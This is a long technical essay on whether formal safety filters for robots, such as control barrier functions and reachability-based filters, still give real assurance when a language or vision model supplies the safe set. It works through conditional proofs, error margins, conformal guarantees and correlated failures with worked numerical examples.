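# Whether formal safety filters for robots add real assurance when the safe set is learned

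## What a safety filter does and what changes when its safe set is learned

A safety filter is a small program that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It lets a command through unchanged if the command keeps the robot inside a set of permitted states, and otherwise alters it. Engineers have put such filters on cars, drones, walking machines and teams of robots, and for the common designs they can prove that the filtered robot will never leave the set. The proof takes the set as given. In the classical designs an engineer specifies it, usually as a distance to keep from known obstacles. In much recent work a trained model produces it instead, often a large language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. How much assurance the proof still provides when a model produces the set is disputed.

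### A cup of water and a laptop

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup of water across a table with an open laptop on it. An ordinary collision check allows the arm to hold the cup above the laptop because nothing touches, but a spill there would ruin the laptop. A dry sponge could take the same route without harm. The arm's commands come from either a person steering it remotely or a learned controller. The filter corrects these commands, and their source is called the nominal policy.

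The safe set here consists of every position of the robot's hand outside the space above the laptop. To describe it to a computer, Brunke and colleagues copy the cloud of 3D points that a depth camera records on the laptop, lift the copy beyond the arm's reach, and fit a smooth rounded block around both clouds. They then derive a function h of the robot's state that is positive outside the block, zero on its surface and negative inside, so the safe set is every state where h ≥ 0.

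What keeps the robot there is a limit on how fast h may fall, the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If in every state some available command satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function (CBF). For example, if h is the cup's distance in centimetres from the forbidden block and α(h) = 2h per second, the cup may approach at up to 40 cm/s from 20 cm away, at up to 10 cm/s from 5 cm away, and not at all at the surface. The choice of α sets how cautious the filter is. In one demonstration with a cup of water near some books, Brunke and colleagues changed α from h² to h²/4, which cut the permitted speed of approach to a quarter at every distance.

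*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s: the system stays in the set if h is not falling at the set's edge. Some later versions required that h never fall anywhere in the set, which would prevent the cup from ever moving closer to the laptop. The modern condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as the system nears the edge.

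The filter enforces the condition by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all commands u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

In this formula x is the robot's state, u_nom is the nominal policy's command, f(x) describes how the state changes by itself, and g(x) describes how commands affect it. The left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out. Because u enters the constraint linearly and the objective quadratically, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough for live control; Brunke and colleagues ran their filter 45 times a second. Suppose commands set the hand's velocity directly, and the policy commands 30 cm/s towards the block and 10 cm/s sideways with 5 cm to spare. The filter would reduce the speed towards the block to 10 cm/s and leave the sideways speed unchanged. If the policy had commanded only 8 cm/s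 towards the block, the filter would have changed nothing.

The result is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the barrier condition guarantees this, provided the slope of h does not vanish on the edge of the set and the equations of motion are right. The condition also drives the robot back towards the set if a disturbance pushes it out, because h becomes negative, −α(h) becomes positive, and h must then rise towards zero.

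Forward invariance requires more than being safe at the moment. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can satisfy every constraint now and already be unable to avoid a violation whatever the command, like an arm swinging at full speed a centimetre from a screen. A usable safe set must exclude such states, and barrier functions are one way to do this. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an older method that needs more computation, works backwards from the failures to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. A predictive filter checks at each step that a safe backup manoeuvre still exists.

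### Where the set comes from

This mathematics doesn't determine whether the block covers the right object, or whether there should be a block at all. That information has to come from elsewhere, and researchers have used trained models to supply it in three main ways.

In the most direct of these, models find the hazards and geometry encloses them in simple shapes. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a filter of this kind, AEGIS, for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot motions. A vision-language model (VLM) is given an image and the task instruction and prompted to name the single most critical obstacle, and it outputs a phrase such as "Red milk carton". An object detector finds the part of the image that best matches the phrase, and depth readings convert that part into 3D points. The filter then discards the 20% of points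 farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster of the rest. It represents the obstacle as the smallest ellipsoid around that cluster and the robot's hand as a second ellipsoid, and h measures the gap between them. An error at any stage carries through to h, and the filter adds no constraint for a second hazard on the table.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, argue that a VLM is too slow to run inside the control loop, so filters like AEGIS query it once at the start and their obstacle positions go out of date as soon as something moves. Their own filter segments every movable object, follows each one with a fast tracker, and uses the VLA model's attention weights to work out which object the robot is reaching for. It treats everything else as an obstacle, and the target too when the attention signal is ambiguous. Unlike AEGIS, it can therefore treat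 an object as a hazard without a VLM naming it, though the segmentation model must still detect the object.

Distance to an obstacle cannot express the rule that water must stay out of the air above electronics, so Brunke and colleagues use a language model to write such rules. Its input is a short description of the scene, the object in the robot's grip and the label of another object nearby. For the cup, it outputs the pair (laptop, above), a flag for caution near the laptop, and a restriction on rotating the cup. Ordinary code then turns the pair into the rounded block, and can handle eleven other spatial relations, such as "under" and "around", in the same way. The restriction on rotation enters the optimisation only as a penalty, because a hard constraint might leave the filter without any permitted command. The invariance theorem therefore does not cover tilting, which is the most obvious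 way to spill a cup.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) applies the same idea to mobile robots that take instructions in plain language. A language model translates a sentence like "be quiet around the bed" into a form with fields for the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits, and a perception module then locates the bed. A person can read and correct the form. The filter simulates possible trajectories instead of using a barrier function, and the researchers note that it does not formally guarantee safety over time.

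Some failures are hard to capture either as shapes or as rules. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, take the case of an arm lifting an open bag of Skittles, where the aim is to avoid a spill. They train a world model, in the robotics sense of a learned predictor of what happens next, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how z changes with each action. A classifier trained on images of safe and failed states gives every z a score ℓ(z), negative for failure. They then approximate a value for each state inside the world model:

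V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the worst score that lies ahead if the robot does its best from now on. Once V falls below zero the model predicts that a spill is unavoidable, so the filter switches to a backup policy as V approaches that point. This is a latent safety filter. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, add a written constraint to the input, so that one network can score the same scene differently under different rules. In these designs the hazard is learned and, with Nakamura and colleagues, so are the laws of motion. They are frank about the consequence. Even an exact solution would assure only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

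### The perception assumption

The true safe set contains the states that are harmless, and the supplied safe set contains the states that the filter permits. The perception assumption is that the supplied set lies inside the true one. Under this assumption, the robot is safe because the barrier condition keeps it in the supplied set, where every state is harmless. But if the language model leaves the laptop out of its answer, no block is placed over the keyboard, h stays positive along the whole route, and the filter passes every command that carries the water across. The proof is still correct, and the robot never leaves the supplied set, but that set now includes harmful states.

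*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) calls a computed boundary conservative where it lies inside the true one and overly permissive where it extends beyond it. A conservative set restricts the robot's movement unnecessarily, while a permissive one violates the perception assumption. Brunke and colleagues measured both kinds of error on a benchmark of more than 50 correct constraints. With a separate query for each relation, the language model GPT-4o found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct. The incorrect constraints send the arm on needless detours, but the missing 1% matters more for the guarantee. The true share of missed constraints may be higher, since they adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data.

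The guarantee depends on more than the perception assumption. For a navigation filter with a learned barrier, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists a static environment, an accurate model of the robot, full knowledge of its state, and a learned function that satisfies the barrier condition. Together these imply forward invariance of the predicted safe set, which may differ from the true one. Hu and colleagues state the accuracy assumption in their theorem, which begins "Assuming accurate safety assessment".

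Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give arguments of this kind a general form:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is a mathematical model of the system, x is the material used to design it, such as training data, and Ĝ is the guarantee that somebody has proved about them. On the right, w is the real system, e is its surroundings, and G is the corresponding claim about the world. The assumptions A connect the two sides, and u stands for m, x, w and e together. In the cup example, Ĝ is the claim that the modelled hand never enters the block, A includes the premise that the block covers the space above the actual laptop, and G is the claim that no water passes over the laptop.

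This type of guarantee is conditional. If A fails, G may still be true, because the cup may happen to take another route, but the proof no longer gives any reason to believe it. Even a rigorous proof of Ĝ is not evidence for A. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. They found that papers often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

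Safety is a fact about the system, while assurance is justified confidence, based on the evidence people hold, that the system is safe enough. An unfiltered arm that never happens to carry water over a laptop is safe, but nobody has any assurance of it. Formal verification supplies only part of the evidence. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an architecture that places a formally verified supervisor over unverified robot software. It reports that this architecture can prevent unsafe outcomes, but says a full safety argument must also define the safe states, the recovery procedures and the tolerance to faults. Whether a filter around a learned set reduces harm is therefore a separate question from whether its proof justifies more confidence.

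### Two positions

Without a filter, a VLA model can cause a spill because it fails to register the laptop, or because it registers the laptop but moves badly. Supporters of filters point out that a correct one removes the second cause even if the first remains. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that if enforcement sits outside the foundation model, the large pretrained network that does the perceiving and planning, engineers can verify and update it independently, and the model cannot bypass it when the robot acts. A robot whose safety depends on training alone has no external mechanism to stop a dangerous motion in a situation unlike its training data, and catastrophes are so rare in real data that a network has little chance to learn from them. Supporters also see an advantage in confining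 the remaining uncertainty to the safe set, because whether there is a laptop on the table, and where, is a narrow question. People can test a model's answers to it, measure the error rate and swap in a better model without touching the filter. They therefore consider exact enforcement an improvement even when the map of hazards is uncertain.

The opposing view is that the proof covers the part of safety that was never much in doubt, since keeping a hand out of a known ellipsoid is routine control engineering. The hard part in a kitchen or a hospital ward is knowing what the hazards are, and that knowledge comes from the unverified model. Kim and colleagues grant that filters on actions rely on predefined unsafe sets and accurate models of motion, and that these assumptions often fail in unstructured environments. The model that supplies the set may also share weaknesses with the policy it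 is meant to check. In the design of Park and colleagues, the policy's own attention determines which object is left off the list of obstacles. Bad light or an unfamiliar object can then make both fail at once, in exactly the situation for which the filter exists. The filter's corrections can also push a VLA model into states that its training never covered, where its actions become unreliable, as Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. The most serious objection is that the label "provably safe" suggests far more assurance than the filter provides. If nobody can check the condition of a conditional guarantee while the robot runs, the guarantee supports no more confidence than the error rate of the model behind it. An operator who believes the label may drop the fences, low speeds and human supervision that the error rate would have called for.

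## What the theorems prove and what they assume

Any theorem about a filter with a learned safe set has to assume something about the learned part. The strongest assumption is that the model's output is correct. Weaker ones are that its error stays within a known bound or that errors are rare. In other work, the barrier function is itself a neural network, and a computer checks it against hazards that somebody has specified. In each case, it matters whether anyone can check the assumption before the robot starts or while it moves.

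### Perception taken as correct

The theorem for AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues built for VLA models, is of the most demanding type. It guarantees that the robot's hand never collides with the obstacle if three conditions hold:

- The safety assessment is accurate. The VLM has named the object that the robot might hit, and the detector has found that object in the image.
- The filtering of the 3D points is precise. It removes stray points and keeps those that belong to the obstacle.
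- The representation is complete. One ellipsoid strictly encloses the whole obstacle and the other encloses the whole hand.

The proof relies on further premises that the theorem does not list. The hand must start clear of the obstacle, with h above zero. The optimiser must find a command that satisfies the barrier condition at every moment, and the hand must move as the model predicts, which in the simulations means that a translation command u produces a velocity of 0.2u. The obstacle must also stay still, because the filter's state includes the hand's position but not the obstacle's.

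The function h is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a flat plane that touches the hand's ellipsoid, and the filter tilts the plane to maximize this distance. Earlier work shows that h is a valid barrier function. Since h starts positive, the barrier condition keeps it from becoming negative, so the two ellipsoids never overlap. The hand lies inside one ellipsoid and the obstacle inside the other, so the hand and the obstacle cannot touch.

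Everything before that last step concerns only the modeled shapes. The last step requires the real obstacle to lie inside its ellipsoid, which AEGIS does not ensure because it discards the farthest 20% of the points before fitting. If the obstacle is a thin rod 30 cm long with points spread evenly along it, AEGIS discards the points in the outer 3 cm at each end, and the ellipsoid stops about 3 cm short of both tips. The hand can then touch a tip while h is still positive.

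Engineers can check the hand's ellipsoid once, in advance, by measuring the hand. Checking the obstacle's ellipsoid during operation would require a more reliable source of the obstacle's shape than the robot's cameras, and a robot with such a source would already be using it. Hu and colleagues plot h over a run and present its staying positive as confirmation of the guarantee. But the software computes h from the estimated ellipsoid, so h would also stay positive if that ellipsoid were in the wrong place. Some collisions still occurred in their trials. They attribute these to misidentified obstacles, poor localisation, point filtering that made the estimated obstacles too small, and the arm's other links, which the theorem does not cover.

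### Perception wrong by a bounded amount

These premises fail most mildly when the robot detects the obstacle but places it slightly wrong. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a box whose face is 1.00 m away. The perception system estimates the distance as 1.10 m, and the filter keeps the robot 0.05 m from the estimated face. It therefore lets the robot advance to 1.05 m, and the robot hits the box at 1.00 m. If p is the distance travelled, the filter's barrier function is h = 1.05 − p, which equals 0.05 at impact. The robot has never left the safe set supplied to the filter, so the theorem still holds. If α(h) = 2h per second, as in the earlier cup example, the filter permits an impact at 10 cm/s.

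If engineers know that the estimate is never off by more than 0.10 m, they can subtract 0.10 m from the permitted distance as a margin. The robot then stops at 0.95 m, with the intended 5 cm to spare.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended this idea to systems whose state is more complicated than a distance. Their filter uses a stricter barrier condition:

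∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(A + B‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here x̂ is the estimated state and ε is the largest possible distance between x̂ and the true state. The constants A and B limit how quickly the terms of the ordinary condition can change with the state, A for the terms that do not involve the command and B for those that do. The extra term therefore limits how much the ordinary condition can differ between the estimated state and the true one. A command that satisfies the stricter condition at x̂ also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state, and forward invariance follows as before.

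For the box, take the state to be the distance to its face. Commands have the same effect at every distance, so B = 0. Only α(h) = 2h varies, so A = 2 per second. With ε = 0.10 m, the condition reduces to u ≤ 2(h − 0.10), and the permitted speed reaches zero when the computed h is 0.10 m, at a distance of 0.95 m. This is the margin one would expect from common sense. The term with B matters for machines on which the effect of a command depends on the state, because a large command is then risky when the state is uncertain.

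Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled platform that has to balance. They set the filter to keep the Segway within 2 m of its starting point, drove it forwards at 1 m/s, and estimated its position with a camera. With an ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit while the true position went past it, as with the box. With the stricter condition and ε = 0.4 m, both stayed within the limit. They had chosen 0.4 m beforehand by comparing the camera's estimates with measurements from a motion-capture system, which they treated as the true positions.

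The error bound is therefore an empirical claim, tested before use and only under the conditions of the test. Dean and colleagues suggest deriving it from the training data. In their model the error at a state is at most

Lγ + σ/√N

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, L reflects how quickly the correct answer changes from state to state, and σ reflects the noise in the data. With four times as many examples nearby the second term halves, and with none nearby there is no bound at all. They point out that machine-learning theory usually concerns the average error, while a safety proof needs a bound at every single point, and they call their own model simplified. In one simulation they trained an estimator on 800 labelled images and assumed a bound of 0.2. The largest error during the robust filter's run was 0.201. The simulated Segway stayed in its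 safe set, but strictly speaking the theorem did not apply to that run.

The theorem also requires each measurement to determine the state uniquely. A fixed camera with a view of the whole machine may satisfy this. If a cabinet hides a person, the image is the same whether or not the person is there, so no network can recover the state from it. If ε is too large, no command satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error that a given barrier function can tolerate. In practice they add a slack variable, which lets the optimiser violate the constraint with a penalty, and they acknowledge that the filter may then not enforce safety.

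The error also grows as the state estimate ages. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among the requirements for a filter, along with feasible corrections and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. If the box is a cart moving towards the robot at 0.5 m/s and the estimate is 0.2 s old, the cart has since moved 0.10 m. That uses up the whole margin even if the original estimate was perfect.

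Later work tries to weaken the requirement for a known error bound. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) describes a robust barrier function that engineers can construct without knowing the size of the error. However, *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) points out that when the errors are large, this kind of filter keeps the system inside an enlarged version of the safe set, which can include unsafe states.

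GUARDIAN, the filter of Rober and colleagues, recalculates the uncertainty in the system's state at every step. It protects a system that uses a neural network to estimate its state from images, which an attacker may have altered slightly. A verification tool computes the lowest and highest estimates the network could give for any image within the assumed attack strength of the one received. The software widens this range by the network's ordinary error, which engineers measure after training, to get a box of states that contains the true one. The filter passes the nominal command only if it leads to a safe next state from every state in the box. Otherwise it picks the command with the best worst case.

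The box may include states from which no command is safe, so the proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that near the edge of the safe set, one direction of command improves safety for all neighbouring states. Near the edge of a runway, for example, steering towards the centre line helps whatever the aircraft's exact position. The second is that the box is small enough that all the endangered states in it share such a direction when the filter intervenes. The true state is in the safe set, so some command keeps it there. That command is unknown, but the filter pushes as far as it can in the shared safe direction, which is at least as safe.

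Rober and colleagues note that engineers can check the assumption about directions offline, because it depends only on the equations of motion and the safe set. The size of the box depends on how sensitive the network is to the current image, so the software must check it at runtime. This improves on AEGIS, since a robot whose check fails can slow down or stop. During operation, nothing checks that the network's ordinary error stays within its measured bound or that the attacker is no stronger than assumed.

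The GUARDIAN paper tested its filter on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with images of 8 by 16 pixels. Without a filter, the attack steered the aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on, as did all 100,000 trajectories sampled from the possible states, although the box bounding those states extended past the runway's edge for a few metres. The problem had only three state variables and one command. The work of computing the underlying safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method is far from being usable on a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen.

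### Guarantees that hold most of the time

Conformal prediction replaces the hard bound with one that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers set up 99 scenes like those the robot will work in. In each scene, they record how much the perception system overestimates the distance to the obstacle. They then take the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, say 0.10 m. In the next scene, the error will be at most 0.10 m with at least 90% probability.

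The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new scene is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted errors. In 90 of those places, it does not exceed the 90th smallest of the original errors. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, engineers take the calibration error at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The argument makes no assumptions about the network or the distribution of errors. It assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable.

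The 90% is an average over scenes. If one scene in ten contains a glass object, coverage could be 98% in scenes without glass and 20% in scenes with it. The 90% also applies to one scene at a time. Over ten independent scenes, the chance that the margin is sufficient in all of them is about 35%.

The exchangeability premise fails when working conditions differ from the calibration data. Suppose engineers calibrate in daylight and get a margin of 0.10 m, but estimates at night are off by 0.30 m. The margin is then too small in every night scene, yet the calculation still gives 90% coverage because it uses only the daylight data. The engineers would have to measure errors at night to discover this. Even under constant lighting, the states in a robot's run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before.

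Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops the premise and adjusts the margin at every step instead:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here α is the miss rate that the engineers accept, err_t is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. A smaller α_t means a wider margin. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so α_t stays level only with one miss for every four successes. α_t cannot drift far, because a low enough value makes the margin infinite, and an infinite margin never fails. The average miss rate therefore approaches α whatever the data. If α_t starts at 0.2, the average is within 17 percentage points of α after 100 steps and within 3 after 600. But the method requires feedback after each step on whether the last bound held.

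Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply adaptive conformal inference to latent safety filters. Their method, ACoFi, starts from a learned value function V, like the one Nakamura and colleagues trained, whose score estimates how safe a state is. Before each step, a companion network predicts the score of the state that the nominal action will lead to. ACoFi subtracts a margin from this prediction and switches to the backup policy if the result is too low. After the step, V scores the state the robot actually reached, and ACoFi adjusts the margin by comparing that score with the prediction.

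Huriot and colleagues prove that in the long run the new score falls below its predicted bound in at most a share α of all steps. It follows that, in the long run, at most a share α of steps are nominal actions that lead to a state V scores below the safety threshold. Both results concern the scores, not collisions or spills. The researchers call this a soft guarantee and say it does not certify the backup policy as safe. A step with an infinite margin counts as a success, because the bound cannot fail at that step.

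After each step, ACoFi checks its prediction against the learned value function V. Suppose V gives high scores to states in which the cup of water is above the laptop. The prediction before each step and the score after it agree, so every step counts as a success. α_t rises, the margin shrinks to zero, and ACoFi interferes less and less. Huriot and colleagues suggest assuming that errors in the scores correlate with changes in actual safety. This is plausible when the robot's motion changes, because the robot then reaches states that the network did not predict. It is much less plausible for a hazard that the network never learned.

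The ACoFi experiments test changes of the first kind. They train the filter on a simulated car with constant speed and exact steering, then disturb the steering at random. Over runs of about 600 steps, the car spent an average of 19.9 steps below the threshold without a filter, 4.8 with a fixed switching rule and 1.7 with ACoFi. In a harder environment with runs of 1,000 steps, the count fell from 140 with the fixed rule to 20 with ACoFi at its strictest setting. At that setting, the car reached an average of only 0.8 goals per run, compared with 5.9 without a filter. The counts show that ACoFi corrects well for the network's prediction errors when the motion is disturbed. But they also rely on V, so they don't show how often the car was in real danger.

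### Proofs about a learned barrier function

The barrier function may also be a network, because suitable functions are hard to find by hand for complicated machines. The network then has to satisfy the barrier condition at every state, and training alone does not ensure this. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) tested such networks at sampled states in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, a plain network met the conditions at 48% of the sampled states, and one with a bounded output at 75%. Even if a network met them at every sampled state, it could still fail at states that were not sampled.

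*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a proof that covers all states. The software divides the state space into small triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In each region it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its slope and the equations of motion. If the barrier condition holds even with the least favourable bounds, it holds throughout the region. If it fails even with the most favourable ones, the region contains a counterexample. Otherwise the software splits the region in two and checks each half.

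This made verification much faster. The software verified a network with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an older solver. It verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in under three minutes, while the older solver ran out of time. The hardest of the six benchmarks took 36 minutes and more than three million regions. In all six cases the proof covered the entire state space and was not probabilistic.

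The problem that Vertovec and colleagues solve begins with "Given the dynamics", a safe set S and a candidate network B. They prove the first of the two inclusions below, and the second is the perception assumption:

{states with B ≥ 0} ⊆ S ⊆ true safe set

If the person or model that defined S left out the laptop, the software would still issue the same certificate. The proof also assumes the equations of motion, but engineers can test those in advance by moving the robot and measuring what happens. They cannot test in advance whether S includes the hazards in a room the robot has not yet entered. When S comes from a VLM, it also changes with every scene, and the proof for one S does not carry over to the next.

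*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* uses a different construction that makes part of the proof unnecessary. The learned function is the measured distance to the obstacles minus a nonnegative correction from the network, which accounts for the robot's speed and limited ability to turn. Because the correction can only shrink the safe set, no error in the network can place a known obstacle inside it. But a correction that is too small may still let the robot approach too fast to stop. The property also holds only for "represented" obstacles, those that appear in the network's input. If the sensors or the detector miss an obstacle, the measured distance does not account for it.

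### Mislocated hazards and missed hazards

The box at 1.00 m was detected but mislocated. Now suppose the perception system misses the box and detects only a wall behind it, at 3.00 m. With a clearance of 0.05 m and a margin of 0.10 m, the filter lets the robot drive to 2.85 m, straight through the box. A margin of 0.50 m moves the limit to 2.45 m, which is still beyond the box. It would take a margin of about 2 m to stop the robot short of the box, at 0.95 m, and a robot that keeps 2 m away from everything it detects can do very little. If the wall were 10 m away, even that margin would not be enough. If the system detected nothing, there would be no constraint to add a margin to.

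Mislocating an obstacle and omitting one cause different errors in the barrier function. Let h₁ be the barrier function for the wall and h₂ the one for the box. The true safe set corresponds to the smaller of the two values at each state, but the filter uses only h₁. Mislocating the wall by 0.10 m changes h₁ by 0.10 everywhere. Leaving out the box makes the filter's value too high by h₁ − h₂ wherever the box is nearer, and this difference depends on the distance to the remaining obstacles. The theorems for bounded errors require an error bound ε before the robot starts, and for an omitted hazard the only safe bound is the size of the workspace. A VLM adds another problem because its answer is a name. If it names the wrong object instead of "red milk carton", the error can't be measured in centimetres the way an error in distance can.

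A missing rule is worse still, because better sensing doesn't help. Suppose the arm carries the cup of water, and the filter has a constraint against touching the laptop but none against holding water above it. A margin of 0.10 m makes the cup pass 10 cm higher, but a spill would still land on the keyboard. The margin can enlarge only the regions that existing rules forbid, and no rule forbids carrying water above the laptop.

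Statistical guarantees can at least account for missed hazards. Engineers can treat a missed hazard in a calibration scene as an infinite error. If this happens in more than about one scene in ten, a 90% guarantee requires an infinite margin, and the robot cannot move. If it happens less often, the margin stays finite and the misses count toward the 10% of failures that the guarantee allows. The guarantee then bounds how often the robot meets an uncovered hazard, provided that working conditions match the calibration scenes and that the people who labelled those scenes recognised every hazard in them.

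Some designs cover undetected hazards by assuming in advance that they might be there. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) addresses a vehicle hidden from view. An ordinary filter considers only detected vehicles, so it may let the robot go where it could not avoid a hidden vehicle that then appears. OcclusionCBF instead predicts every position that a hidden vehicle could reach and keeps a backup manoeuvre available that avoids them all. The theorem covers any hidden vehicle whose motion stays within the prediction. This depends on someone specifying beforehand what may be hidden and how fast it can move, and on the robot knowing which parts of its surroundings it cannot see. If its detector misses a box in plain view, the robot has no indication that something is there.

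The same limit applies to work on short-range sensors. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, note that classical filters assume a barrier function known everywhere. They prove forward invariance for a filter that accounts for obstacles only once they come within sensing range. Within that range, however, they assume the barrier function is correct.

Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*, avoid the need to recognise objects. They criticise earlier proofs for assuming that a single observation reveals the state within a bounded error, and they define the barrier function directly on the readings of a Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with beams of light. Anything that reflects a beam then counts as an obstacle, whether or not a model can recognise it. They do not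 model sensor noise, however, and they assume that no obstacle has spikes thinner than the gap between neighbouring beams. With 360 beams spaced evenly around the robot, that gap is about 1.7 cm at a distance of 1 m, so a thin table leg could fall between two of them. An engineer can check this assumption by inspecting a room, but nobody can check a VLM's answers that way.

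## When a conditional guarantee lowers the total risk

A filter may lower the chance that a robot will do harm in a real room even if nobody can verify its safe set, but it may also raise that chance. A theorem about the supplied set does not give the chance of harm. Whether the filter lowers or raises it depends on three quantities. Here, an encounter is one occasion on which the robot works near something it could damage, such as one trip across the table with the cup of water.

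- u is the chance that the unfiltered policy causes harm in an encounter.
- m is the chance that the supplied safe set misses the hazard, given that the policy is about to cause harm.
- w is the chance that the filter itself causes harm in an encounter, by stopping or swerving when it should have left the command alone.

If the filter enforces its set correctly, the policy's mistakes get through only when the set misses the hazard, so

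risk with the filter = u·m + w

Suppose the policy would spill water on the laptop in 50 of every 1,000 trips (u = 0.05), the learned safe set misses the laptop in 2% of those cases (m = 0.02), and the filter does no harm of its own. The filter then reduces spills from 50 to 1 per 1,000 trips. If the situations that confuse the policy often confuse the model behind the set too, m might be 0.5, and 25 spills would remain even though the filter's code and proof are the same. In a third case, the policy is good (u = 0.001), m is again 0.02, and the filter's interventions cause harm in 2 of every 1,000 trips (w = 0.002). The filter then about doubles the risk, from 1 harmful event per 1,000 trips to 2.02.

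The filter lowers the total risk when w < u(1 − m), where u is the policy's rate of harm per encounter without the filter, m is the fraction of that harm the filter fails to prevent, and w is the rate of harm the filter itself causes. With m = 0.02 and w = 0.002, the filter helps only if the policy alone does harm more than about once in 490 encounters. A filter that makes a clumsy policy safer can therefore increase the risk when a more skilful policy replaces it.

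### Why the average miss rate is the wrong number

The miss rate m covers only the moments when the policy is about to do harm. Those moments are not a random sample of scenes, so m can differ from the average miss rate that developers usually report for a set of test scenes.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 encounters happen in poor light. In good light, the policy is about to cause harm in 2% of encounters and the model's miss rate is 1%. In poor light, the policy is about to cause harm in 32% of encounters and the miss rate is 11%. Averaged over all encounters, u is 0.05 and the miss rate is 2%, as in the first example. But 320 of the 500 dangerous moments come in poor light. The model misses the hazard in about 35 of those and in about 2 of the other 180. The total is about 37 harmful events, so m is 7.4%. Applying the average miss rate to all 500 dangerous moments would give 10 harmful events.

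The policy and the model do not influence each other in this example. Within each kind of light they fail independently, and they still fail together too often, because poor light is hard for both. Reliability engineers know the problem from systems with two redundant programs, or channels. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite the general formula for channels A and B:

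P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the chance that A fails on a particular input, and θ_B is the same for B. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In the example, the product is 0.001 and the covariance is 0.0027, so most of the remaining risk comes from the covariance.

The best-known evidence that versions of a program tend to fail together in practice is an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli (1993) describe in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together so much more often than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood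 and Rushby add that a second version can still bring considerable benefit on average, so dependence reduces the gain but does not necessarily remove it.

A filter and a VLA policy often have more in common than two versions of a program do. Many filters take their images from the camera that also feeds the policy, so glare on the lens can hide the laptop from both. The arm can also block the view. When it does, the tracker in Park and colleagues' filter keeps an object at its last known position. If the object moves in the meantime, the filter protects the wrong place, and the policy can't see the object either. Aviation has had similar problems. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which came from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. The rest of the flight-control software used diverse designs, but this algorithm had no diverse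 backup.

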